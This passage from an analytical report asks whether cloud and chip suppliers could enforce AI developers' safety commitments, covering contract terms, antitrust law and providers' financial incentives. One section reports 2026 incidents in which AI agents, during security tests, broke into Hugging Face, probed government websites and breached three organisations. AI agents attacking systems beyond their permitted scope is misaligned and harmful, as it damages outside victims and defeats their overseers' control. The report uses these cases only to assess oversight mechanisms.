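Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can give notice for any reason or none, so it won't need a clause about harming humanity to cut off Anthropic's compute. This gives Musk a lot of power over Anthropic but very little power to enforce a particular promise, because Anthropic could lose the compute even if it followed its scaling policy, or keep the compute even if it broke the policy. Musk has not publicly connected his condition to that policy.

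His condition would also come too late to prevent harm, because an AI has to "engage in actions" before it meets Musk's test.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, since it makes Grok. If it took the chips back after an accident involving Claude, outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about humanity, wanted to train Grok, or wanted to hurt a rival. Musk had already given a commercial reason when he said SpaceX might need the compute. Other AI developers would therefore learn little from the episode about how to behave.

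In the earlier model of deterrence, suppose that Anthropic had a 20% chance of losing the contract even if it kept all its promises, which is Munster's figure for the deal ending within two years, and that breaking a promise raised the chance to 25%. If losing the contract cost $10 billion, breaking the promise would add only $0.5 billion to the expected loss, much less than the $2 billion that the developer in the example saved by doing so. Anthropic would face the other $2 billion of expected loss even if it kept all its promises.

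SpaceX may have had little reason to take Colossus 1 back. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If SpaceX still couldn't use the site well for Grok, it would want another tenant before evicting Anthropic. Anthropic also accounted for about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

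A broad standard can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when they signed the contract, and it lets a provider act on a growing risk without waiting for proof. Musk also talked to Anthropic's staff before he agreed to the lease, which is more scrutiny than most data centre customers get. These arguments for the standard would be stronger if someone other than a competitor made the judgement and had to give reasons for it.

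### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of the Israeli military for breaking the company's terms of service. The case shows how a large provider investigated a powerful customer and what action it was willing to take, although the customer was not an AI developer and the rule was Microsoft's own.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, partly from internal Microsoft data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft and an outside firm it hired reviewed the matter, interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

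Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, so the finding covered only part of the ministry's computing.

On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, made the more specific allegation that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and that some of the data was in Europe. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said at the outset that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, so the reviewers had a specific rule to check the allegation against.

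Microsoft acted on 25 September, 50 days after the report and before the review had finished. Brad Smith, the company's president, announced that it had found evidence of violations and disabled certain services. He told employees that Microsoft had not read the military's content. The reviewers had used the company's business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the newspaper's story, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith also acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

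A provider can establish a good deal from its own records if somebody tells it where to look. Microsoft's records could show that a customer used a lot of storage in a particular country, but not what was in the files. Evidence of the contents had to come from people outside Microsoft. A provider that checked an AI developer's billing and usage data would be in a similar position.

Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that Smith did not name the unit. Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the military from moving the same work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who had campaigned against the contract, welcomed the decision as unprecedented but objected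 that most of the contract remained in place.

The official and Nasr agree that the sanction was small, though the official had an obvious reason to play down its effect and Nasr had a reason to ask for more. A narrow cut-off protects people who depend on services unrelated to the breach, but it does little if the customer can carry on under another account. An AI contract would have to apply the sanction to the whole developer, including its subsidiaries and any company that rents machines on its behalf.

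### A clause that could work

Even if an independent auditor judges compliance and the provider only acts on the finding, the contract still has to set the deadlines and sanctions. For example, a hypothetical developer might promise, in the 1 March 2027 version of its framework, to test each new frontier model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before releasing it. The contract could include the following terms, in which the time periods are only examples.

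1. **Promise.** The developer owes the provider the tests listed in the version of 1 March 2027. It may replace them only if the auditor agrees that the new tests are at least as demanding.
2. **Evidence.** Within 10 days of a release, the developer gives the auditor its test reports and logs. The provider supplies its billing records and sees none of the developer's documents.
3. **Finding.** The auditor has 30 days to decide whether the developer kept the promise. The provider can't substitute its own opinion.
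4. **Time to correct.** The developer has 30 days to run the missing tests or withdraw the model. If it breaks the same promise again within a year, it loses this period.
5. **Graded sanction.** If the developer hasn't corrected the breach, it gets no new capacity. After a further 60 days the provider suspends its training clusters, and after 180 days it may end the contract. Customers keep their service until then.
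6. **Appeal.** The developer can take the finding to an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance, and who has 21 days to decide. The cap applies during the appeal, but the provider can't suspend the clusters until it is over.

Under this timetable, a developer that misses the tests faces its first sanction 70 days after the release, loses its training clusters after 130 days and may lose the contract after 250. That is slow for an industry where models can be out of date within months. The provider could speed up the process by asking for the auditor's finding before it allots chips to serve the new model, but every release would then have to wait for the auditor.

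Some dangers require faster action than either allows. The clause could let the provider suspend a model for seven days if the auditor certifies an immediate risk of serious harm, and require the arbitrator's consent for a longer suspension. The provider would have to give up Musk's kind of discretion so that developers could predict the sanction.

#### Who decides to impose it

The sanctions could be automatic, or the provider could choose whether to impose them. Automatic sanctions would prevent the provider from ignoring a breach to protect its income, or from punishing its rivals but not the developers it favors. But an automatic suspension may do more harm than the breach, for example if the developer has missed a minor deadline. A compromise would make the cap automatic and require the arbitrator to approve anything stronger.

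Even an automatic clause fails if the two companies agree to ignore or delete it. American contract law lets them give an outsider, such as a non-profit organisation or the auditor, the right to enforce the clause, and they could require the outsider's consent to any change. But few providers would welcome an outsider who could make them cut off a major customer.

#### Who pays during a suspension

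The contract also has to settle who pays for chips left idle by a suspension. If the developer owes nothing while suspended, the provider loses income every day and has a strong reason to lift the suspension early. If the developer keeps paying, the provider loses nothing but could collect twice by renting the same chips to someone else. One solution is for the developer to keep paying and for the provider to credit it with any income from renting those chips to others. The provider then neither gains nor loses much from the suspension, and the developer pays for most of the harm it caused.

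The clause could also impose fines, but American courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty out of proportion to the loss it is meant to cover. The retailer Genesco used this argument against Visa's charges. A cloud company may lose no money when a customer skips a safety test, so it would have trouble defending a $100 million fine. Withholding further service is easier to defend because it isn't a demand for money.

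### When the developer sues

A provider that cuts off a customer without a right to do so breaks their contract. Suppose a developer pays $1 billion a month for compute and the provider wrongly suspends it for four months. If the developer has to pay $1.4 billion a month for a replacement, it can claim the $1.6 billion difference. It might also claim lost profits, although cloud contracts often limit such claims.

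The provider could lose the rest of the contract too. Anthropic has promised to spend $31.4 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, and it can't cancel unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, as Reuters found in a confidential version of the prospectus. A wrongful suspension might be such a breach and would then release Anthropic from what it still owed. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report, about 80% of Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending can't be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use.

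Long commitments of this kind make sudden enforcement risky for the provider. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected. If a contract doesn't mention the safety framework, a provider would struggle to persuade a court that breaking the framework is a serious breach. The provider would have to negotiate a clause covering the framework when it signs or renews the contract, which may be years before a scandal breaks.

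SpaceX faces much less legal risk because it will soon be able to leave without giving a reason. Such a right also removes the developer's protection against arbitrary treatment. The model clause is meant as a compromise. It could state that a provider who acts on the auditor's finding owes no damages if an arbitrator later overturns the finding, as long as the provider restores service at once. The developer would then bear the losses from an honest mistake, and would probably ask for a lower price or a faster appeal in exchange.

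That protection shouldn't cover bad faith. American courts read a duty of good faith into nearly every contract. If internal emails showed that a provider had pressed the auditor for an adverse finding to free up chips for its own model, the developer would have a strong claim.

### When several providers refuse together

Given the choice, a developer will probably rent from a provider that leaves out the safety clause. Providers might therefore want to agree that they will all include it and refuse service to any developer that breaks it. In the United States, such an agreement could conflict with the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

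A company can generally choose its own customers. If Amazon decided on its own to stop serving a developer, the decision would raise few antitrust questions, at least if Amazon had no monopoly to protect. If Google and Microsoft then separately did the same, that alone would not prove an agreement. But if the companies discussed it first, a court might treat their decisions as a group boycott, in which competitors agree to cut off a business. Google and Microsoft both sell AI models that compete with the developer's.

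The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in 1961. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed, and gas utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal. Radiant Burners, a manufacturer whose burner failed, claimed that its product was safer than approved burners, that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The lower courts had dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. If cloud companies refused compute to any developer without a safety certificate, a developer that failed to get one could make a similar complaint.

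Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the problem. Cloud companies would have a stronger defence if they argued that a certificate gave customers reliable information about safety than if they argued that competition between AI developers was dangerous.

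An independent auditor with published criteria would address part of Radiant's complaint. Each provider could sign its own contracts and decide what to do with a finding. Separate decisions would reduce the legal risk, but a developer could again move to whichever provider is most lenient.

Fear of a lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. Lawfare argues that merely perceiving a risk of antitrust action deters cautious companies. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers at AI companies to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and busy researchers don't ask for a review that would take a long time. Lawyers who hesitate over a conversation about security are unlikely to approve a joint refusal to serve a customer worth billions of dollars.

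#### Proposals for an exemption

Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that, by September 2026, leading companies wanted industry-developed safety standards and more coordination on how fast they build frontier models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that this could prevent a "race to the bottom". Lawfare has asked whether developers may lawfully agree to pause together, since a pause by one company would achieve little.

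An antitrust exemption might let AI developers agree on a slower pace but leave cloud companies exposed to antitrust liability if they jointly cut off a developer that went faster. For the exemption to help with enforcement, Congress would have to include suppliers in it and state whether they may refuse service together or only exchange information.

Lawfare suggests either a safe harbour that protects specified kinds of safety cooperation or a law modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The second would be the smaller change, but the 2015 cybersecurity law that created that exemption expressly does not permit boycotts. A similar AI law might let providers warn one another that an auditor had found a customer breaking its commitment, but each provider would still have to decide alone whether to keep that customer.

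## Whether compute providers have reasons to enforce

A contract can give a compute provider the right to punish a broken safety commitment, but the provider must also want to use that right. In the earlier model, the provider acts only if the liability, reputational harm and other losses it avoids (A, R and O) together exceed the business it gives up (B). Outsiders can now estimate B for one frontier developer, Anthropic, from the registration statement it published on 26 October 2026 and amended in November.

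### What Anthropic owes its cloud companies

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic's minimum spend is $121.3 billion with Google, up to July 2033, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, up to June 2033. The Microsoft figure was about $31 billion in an earlier draft of the filing.

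Amazon also owns a large part of its customer Anthropic. By the end of June 2026 it had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), with $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that Amazon can exchange for shares, and $10 billion in preferred shares. Mint reports that Amazon's shares carry no votes and that it has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board.

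Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that after the listing Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. At the offer price of $83, that stake was worth about $158 billion, considerably more than Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon over ten years.

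Cloud providers also sell Claude on their own platforms. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest on to Anthropic. These sales accounted for about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or 48%, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so less is public about its contracts. The table compares the Anthropic figures with what the companies have announced or the press has reported about OpenAI. Some of the OpenAI figures date from 2025, and later share sales have diluted Microsoft's stake.

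| Provider and customer | Spending the developer has promised | Provider's stake in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110 billion, 2026 to 2036 | 14.7% after the listing |
| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 | 13.7% after the listing |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, 2026 to 2033 | Bought shares at the listing |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 |
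| Oracle and OpenAI | About $300 billion over roughly five years, reported in September 2025 | None announced |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $38 billion agreed in November 2025, and $100 billion more in February 2026 | Investment of up to $50 billion, agreed in February 2026 |

Some of these providers depend heavily on one developer. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of the $578 billion that customers have contracted to spend with Amazon's cloud. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a similar backlog of $625 billion. The share was highest at Oracle, whose reported contract with OpenAI equaled about two thirds of its $455 billion backlog in September 2025. Oracle doesn't train a rival frontier model, so it has less reason than Google or Microsoft to treat OpenAI unfairly, but it could hardly afford to lose OpenAI as a customer.

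### Four conflicts of interest

Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the cloud companies are "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Four conflicts of interest matter for enforcement. Three mostly make a provider too lenient, and the fourth gives it an incentive to abuse its power.

**The provider earns from the developer's growth.** A provider loses income if a customer slows down, even to keep a safety promise. Minimum payments protect part of that income, but not growth above the minimum. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion more in $5 billion portions, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone. Google has tied $20 billion of further investment to performance targets. Both companies are therefore willing to attach conditions to their money, but keeping a promise to pause could make these conditions harder to meet.

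**The provider owns part of the developer.** A public sanction would probably lower the developer's share price, and the provider would bear some of the loss. The provider would also lose if a dangerous model caused an accident, so it has an interest in preventing one. Together, these motives favour a private warning over a public penalty. A private warning may be enough to get the developer to run a test, but other developers never hear about it, so they don't learn what happens to companies that break promises.

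**The provider sells the developer's models.** The fees it earns from these sales give it another reason to be lenient. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the clouds kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales in 2025. That share may have since risen. Anthropic's payments to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to more than a third of its sales through the three clouds, although some of the money went to other partners.

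By the same figures, refusing to host a model is one of the cheaper sanctions for a platform. At the 2025 rate, the platform would lose $160 million in fees for every $1 billion of sales it turned away, and the developer would lose $840 million in revenue, before its costs. The developer would still owe its minimum payments for compute. Anthropic contracts directly with these customers, so it could win some of them back, but a company that buys all its software through one cloud account might not bother to open another.

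**The provider competes with the developer.** Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. It also warns that its reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". A provider that wanted to hurt a competitor could falsely allege a breach of a vague safety promise, or deliver new chips late and blame the builders. It would be harder to prove that the delay was deliberate than that the accusation was false.

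Leniency and abuse by a provider both weaken deterrence, so one doesn't offset the other. A provider might overlook a breach while the developer is making money for it, then cite safety as a reason to cut the developer off when it wants the chips back for its own models. In the earlier model, the leniency lowers s, the chance of punishment after a real breach, and the abuse raises f, the chance of punishment without one.

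Amazon's position is more complicated because it has invested in two rivals. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* notes that Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic came two months after it agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI. If Amazon cut off one of them and the customers moved to the other, Amazon would recover part of its loss, but the punished company would have grounds to suspect it of favouring its other investment.

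### How much it costs to lose a customer

How much a provider loses by cutting off a developer depends mostly on how quickly it can rent the same machines to someone else. Suppose a developer pays a provider $11 billion a year, the yearly average of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, and the contract has five years left. The provider spends $6 billion a year on the buildings and chips whether or not anyone uses them. It spends another $2 billion a year on power and upkeep, which it saves if the machines are off. This leaves a yearly profit of $3 billion while the developer is a customer.

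If the machines stand idle, the provider loses $11 billion of income a year and saves $2 billion, a net loss of $0.75 billion a month. The table compares a shortage of chips with a glut, using assumed waiting times and rents.

| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find new customers | 1 month | 18 months |
| Loss while the machines are idle | $0.75 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Rent that new customers pay | The same | 30% less |
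| Loss from lower rent over the remaining time | None | $11.6 billion |
| Total business given up (B) | $0.75 billion | About $25 billion |

Suppose also that the provider expects to avoid $2 billion of other losses by cutting off the developer. It would then do so during the shortage but not during the glut. At the old rent, it could afford to leave the machines idle for about 2.7 months.

#### Adding the provider's shares

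The calculation changes for a provider that owns part of the developer. If losing Amazon's compute made Anthropic's shares fall by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion in value. The total cost to Amazon of acting during the shortage would then rise from $0.75 billion to about $16.5 billion. At that cost, Amazon would not act just to prevent $2 billion in losses.

Cutting Anthropic off could still be in Amazon's interest if it prevented an accident. An accident that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $79 billion. Cutting Anthropic off would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than about 18 percentage points, but few broken promises are likely to raise the risk that much.

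A milder sanction is much easier to justify. Suppose Amazon refused only to supply new capacity, sold that capacity to someone else and caused Anthropic's shares to fall by 2%. Amazon would lose $3.2 billion. To justify that loss, the refusal would need to reduce the chance of the accident by only about 1.5 percentage points, though it might also do less to prevent the accident. If a part-owner ever enforces a safety promise, it will probably start by refusing new capacity.

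#### How scarce compute is

Compute was still scarce in autumn 2026. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic wrote in its filing that TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand. A provider that lost an ordinary customer could probably have resold the capacity quickly.

A general shortage of compute doesn't guarantee a new customer for every data centre, though. Amazon built its Rainier campus to train and run Anthropic's models. In April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A new customer would need software that runs well on Trainium, but many AI companies have written theirs for Nvidia's chips. Amazon could take months to find enough demand to replace Anthropic, even if Nvidia hardware were scarce elsewhere.

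Google has an easier alternative because it can use its chips for its own Gemini models. A shortage makes a threat from Google more believable, but it also gives Google more to gain from an excuse to take the chips back. The scarcity argument is strongest for a provider that can easily find other customers and has no competing model, and none of the three large clouds meets both conditions.

The shortage may also end before the contracts do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for growth that arrived a year late. If many developers made this mistake at once, cloud providers would have idle data centres and would badly need the customers who could still pay. Providers would therefore be least willing to enforce safety commitments when developers, short of money,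 were most tempted to skip expensive safety work.

### What a provider gains by acting

Four considerations could persuade a provider to act despite these costs.

Someone harmed by a model would normally sue the developer first. Suing the compute provider would be harder because the victim would have to show that a company that only rented out computers owed them a duty of care and breached it. The provider's risk is greatest when the developer can't pay. Anthropic could pay for almost any ordinary accident itself. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, even before its listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After a catastrophe too large for the developer to cover, victims might sue the provider next, but its assets could be too small as well.

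**Damage to the provider's network.** A cloud company has an immediate reason to stop a customer's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) from attacking its systems or its other customers. If attacks keep coming from the company's addresses, outside networks may also block traffic from those addresses. Cloud companies already have staff and procedures for stopping attacks, because they routinely suspend accounts that hackers have taken over. But this motive gives them no reason to act against a developer that skips a promised biological-weapons test, since that does not damage the network.

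Enforcement could strengthen or weaken other customers' trust in a cloud provider. Businesses want the provider to keep dangerous customers off its machines, but they also want to know that it won't suddenly cut them off. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon's cloud, and many of them would be angrier about losing it than about a broken safety commitment that hadn't affected them. Published rules and an independent auditor would reassure other customers that a cut-off was not arbitrary.

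**Fear of regulation.** Providers might enforce promises to persuade lawmakers that no new law is necessary. But the provider would bear the cost alone, while the whole industry would share the benefit. Suppose a provider with a quarter of the market could prevent a law that would cost the industry $8 billion by cutting off a customer, but would lose $4 billion in doing so. The industry would be better off, but the provider would save only $2 billion, so it would leave enforcement to others. Enforcement could also attract regulators, since Anthropic's ties to cloud providers have already drawn antitrust scrutiny.

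Protecting the network is the most dependable of these motives because the provider bears the harm directly and can see it in its own records. Several incidents in 2026 tested this motive.

### What providers did after the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

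Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

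No cloud company publicly announced a suspension, a cap on capacity or a notice of breach after any of these incidents. The developers imposed the known restrictions on themselves. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it in September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic described halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

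There are reasonable explanations for the providers' inaction. They may have complained in private. The developers had stopped the activity by the time the public heard of it, so an emergency suspension would have achieved little. None of the incidents clearly broke a promise that a cloud company had agreed to enforce. The White House Accord's promise that a company's models will not hack or enter systems in unintended ways dates from 29 September, after all of these incidents.

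Even so, this was a fairly easy case for a provider that wanted to act. Cloud companies generally forbid customers to break into other people's systems, so a provider could have acted without interpreting a safety framework or asking an auditor whether a test was adequate. The facts were public, the victims were outsiders and the developers had admitted what happened. If no provider imposed a visible penalty here, a developer has little reason to expect one for missing a safety test when nobody outside the company noticed.

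Meanwhile the commercial ties grew. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an earlier draft of the filing put Anthropic's minimum spending with Google at $111 billion. The figure rose to $114.5 billion in the 26 October version and $121.3 billion a week later. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft were among the technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the November listing. These deals suggest that the investors did not consider the break-ins serious enough to justify giving up the business. They don't prove that the investors ignored the break-ins, since the deals had been under negotiation for a long time.

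### When the US government tried to isolate Anthropic

Companies and governments have been more willing to use this kind of power for other purposes. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage American systems. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* reports that the designation followed Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use.

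The defence department, a customer of Anthropic, tried to use its influence over the companies that supply both of them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so taken literally the order would have forced them to stop renting compute to Anthropic and selling its models. They concluded that the formal designation was narrower than his announcement and kept offering Claude to customers outside the department.

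Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favour, while a judge in Washington sided with the government in a separate, narrower case. Both rulings were under appeal in late October. Anthropic's revenue still grew, reaching $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue for the whole of 2025.

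In this case the government, a very powerful customer, pressed the cloud providers to cut off Anthropic, and they kept serving it. This is reassuring for anyone who wants them to enforce safety commitments, because they didn't readily give in to a political demand. It is also discouraging, because they had billions of dollars at stake and would have the same reason to resist a demand from a safety auditor. The government was also punishing Anthropic for a restriction it had chosen to place on its own technology. A system that made it easy to cut off a developer's compute could be used to force developers to abandon their safety commitments as well as to keep them.

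### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

A supplier can also cut off a customer because it distrusts the customer's owner. Cursor is a popular tool for writing code with AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

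OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. One of its examples was a contract Twitter broke after Musk bought it. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* describes another, Musk's admission in court that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

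OpenAI had evidence of past conduct, which a supplier acting purely out of rivalry would not have. But the evidence concerned Musk's other companies, and OpenAI acted on a prediction about what Cursor's new owner would do. OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, and had just been through a lawsuit with Musk. An outsider can't tell how much each of these contributed to the decision.

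Cursor could also replace most of what it would lose if OpenAI carried out the shutoff in full on 12 November. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic and wrote that his team was talking to OpenAI about a solution. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that programmers could still use the models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised more compute for Claude in Cursor.

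OpenAI could afford to give up Cursor as a customer, and it gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business, a complaint that a cloud company's other customers might share. If a provider cut off developers for reasons of its own, every other customer would have a reason to spread its work across several suppliers, and each of those suppliers would then have less power to enforce anything.

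## What chip suppliers could enforce

A cloud company can suspend a developer within hours because it controls the machines. A chip supplier such as Nvidia earns its money when it sells the chips, and from then on the owner decides who uses them and for what. Nvidia's remaining power comes from things the owner will want later, such as newer chips, software and repairs.

The company that buys the chips is often not the one that trains the model. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports Huang's account to US senators on 3 December 2026 of how the chips are sold. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who add other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud companies. A developer may then rent them. Asked how chips had reached China against US law, Huang said the leak was somewhere among "our customers'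 customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He had good reason to place it far from Nvidia, but a supplier that can lose track of its chips is unlikely to know whether somebody using them skipped a safety test.

### What the supplier still controls

Nvidia decides who gets its newest chips first, which matters most when they are in short supply. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips and expects 100,000 more that are each three times as fast. If Nvidia delays the delivery by six months, the developer spends that time with 200,000 chips instead of the equivalent of 500,000. But the developer could still finish a frontier training run on its existing chips after Nvidia had refused to sell it anything more. On the assumptions used earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster, its 200,000 chips could do 6.2 × 10^26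 operations in 90 days.

Nvidia has fought to keep this choice. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers applying for export licences to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first and that none of those customers were still waiting, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. Nvidia opposed the rule, and the final law omitted it, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) notes.

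Nvidia already withholds support as a penalty. A spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* said that smuggled products get no support, updates or services. Losing these would hurt a frontier developer gradually. Its engineers can write much of their own software, but they would miss security fixes and have trouble replacing faulty parts in a very large cluster. If a cloud company owns the machines, its other customers would suffer too.

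Chip suppliers could use software licences to set terms for companies that get their chips through intermediaries. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its GeForce gaming card drivers has forbidden most use in data centres. A similar clause for AI chips could require whoever installs the driver, which may be the AI developer, to follow a named safety framework. Nvidia would still have to find out about a breach and be willing to sue a customer.

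Nvidia has also limited what a chip will do. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 outsiders had found ways around it on most of the restricted cards. Frontier developers have far more money and expertise than most cryptocurrency miners, so a software-only limit would probably not stop them for long.

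### Whether a refused developer could buy elsewhere

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Chip design is less concentrated. In 2025 analysts commonly put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 80% or more, but these figures tend to leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

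Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips, such as Google's TPU, instead of selling them, so they can cut off a customer's access, as other cloud companies can. Customers whose software is tuned for those chips also find it harder to leave.

Developers have been spreading their orders among several chip suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and announced its own chip with Broadcom. The same month Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. If Nvidia refused to supply either company today, that company would already have engineers who know another supplier's hardware.

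A chip shortage would slow a refused developer's switch to another supplier but wouldn't prevent it. Nvidia's rivals mostly depend on TSMC too and can't suddenly make more chips. If Google gave the developer 100,000 TPUs, it would have to turn away another customer, who could then buy the chips that Nvidia had withheld. The refused developer would lose some months and a lot of engineering work, but little computing power in the long run.

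During a shortage, a cloud company that refuses to serve a developer loses little, because it can rent the same machines to someone else. Nvidia might lose more, because a refusal could lead its best customers to learn to use other chips. Suppose the developer had been spending $20 billion a year on Nvidia chips. Nvidia could sell those chips to another buyer during the shortage and lose nothing. But if the developer rewrites its software for TPUs and gives Google half its orders for the next four years, Nvidia loses $40 billion of sales, which it may not be able to replace once chips are plentiful.

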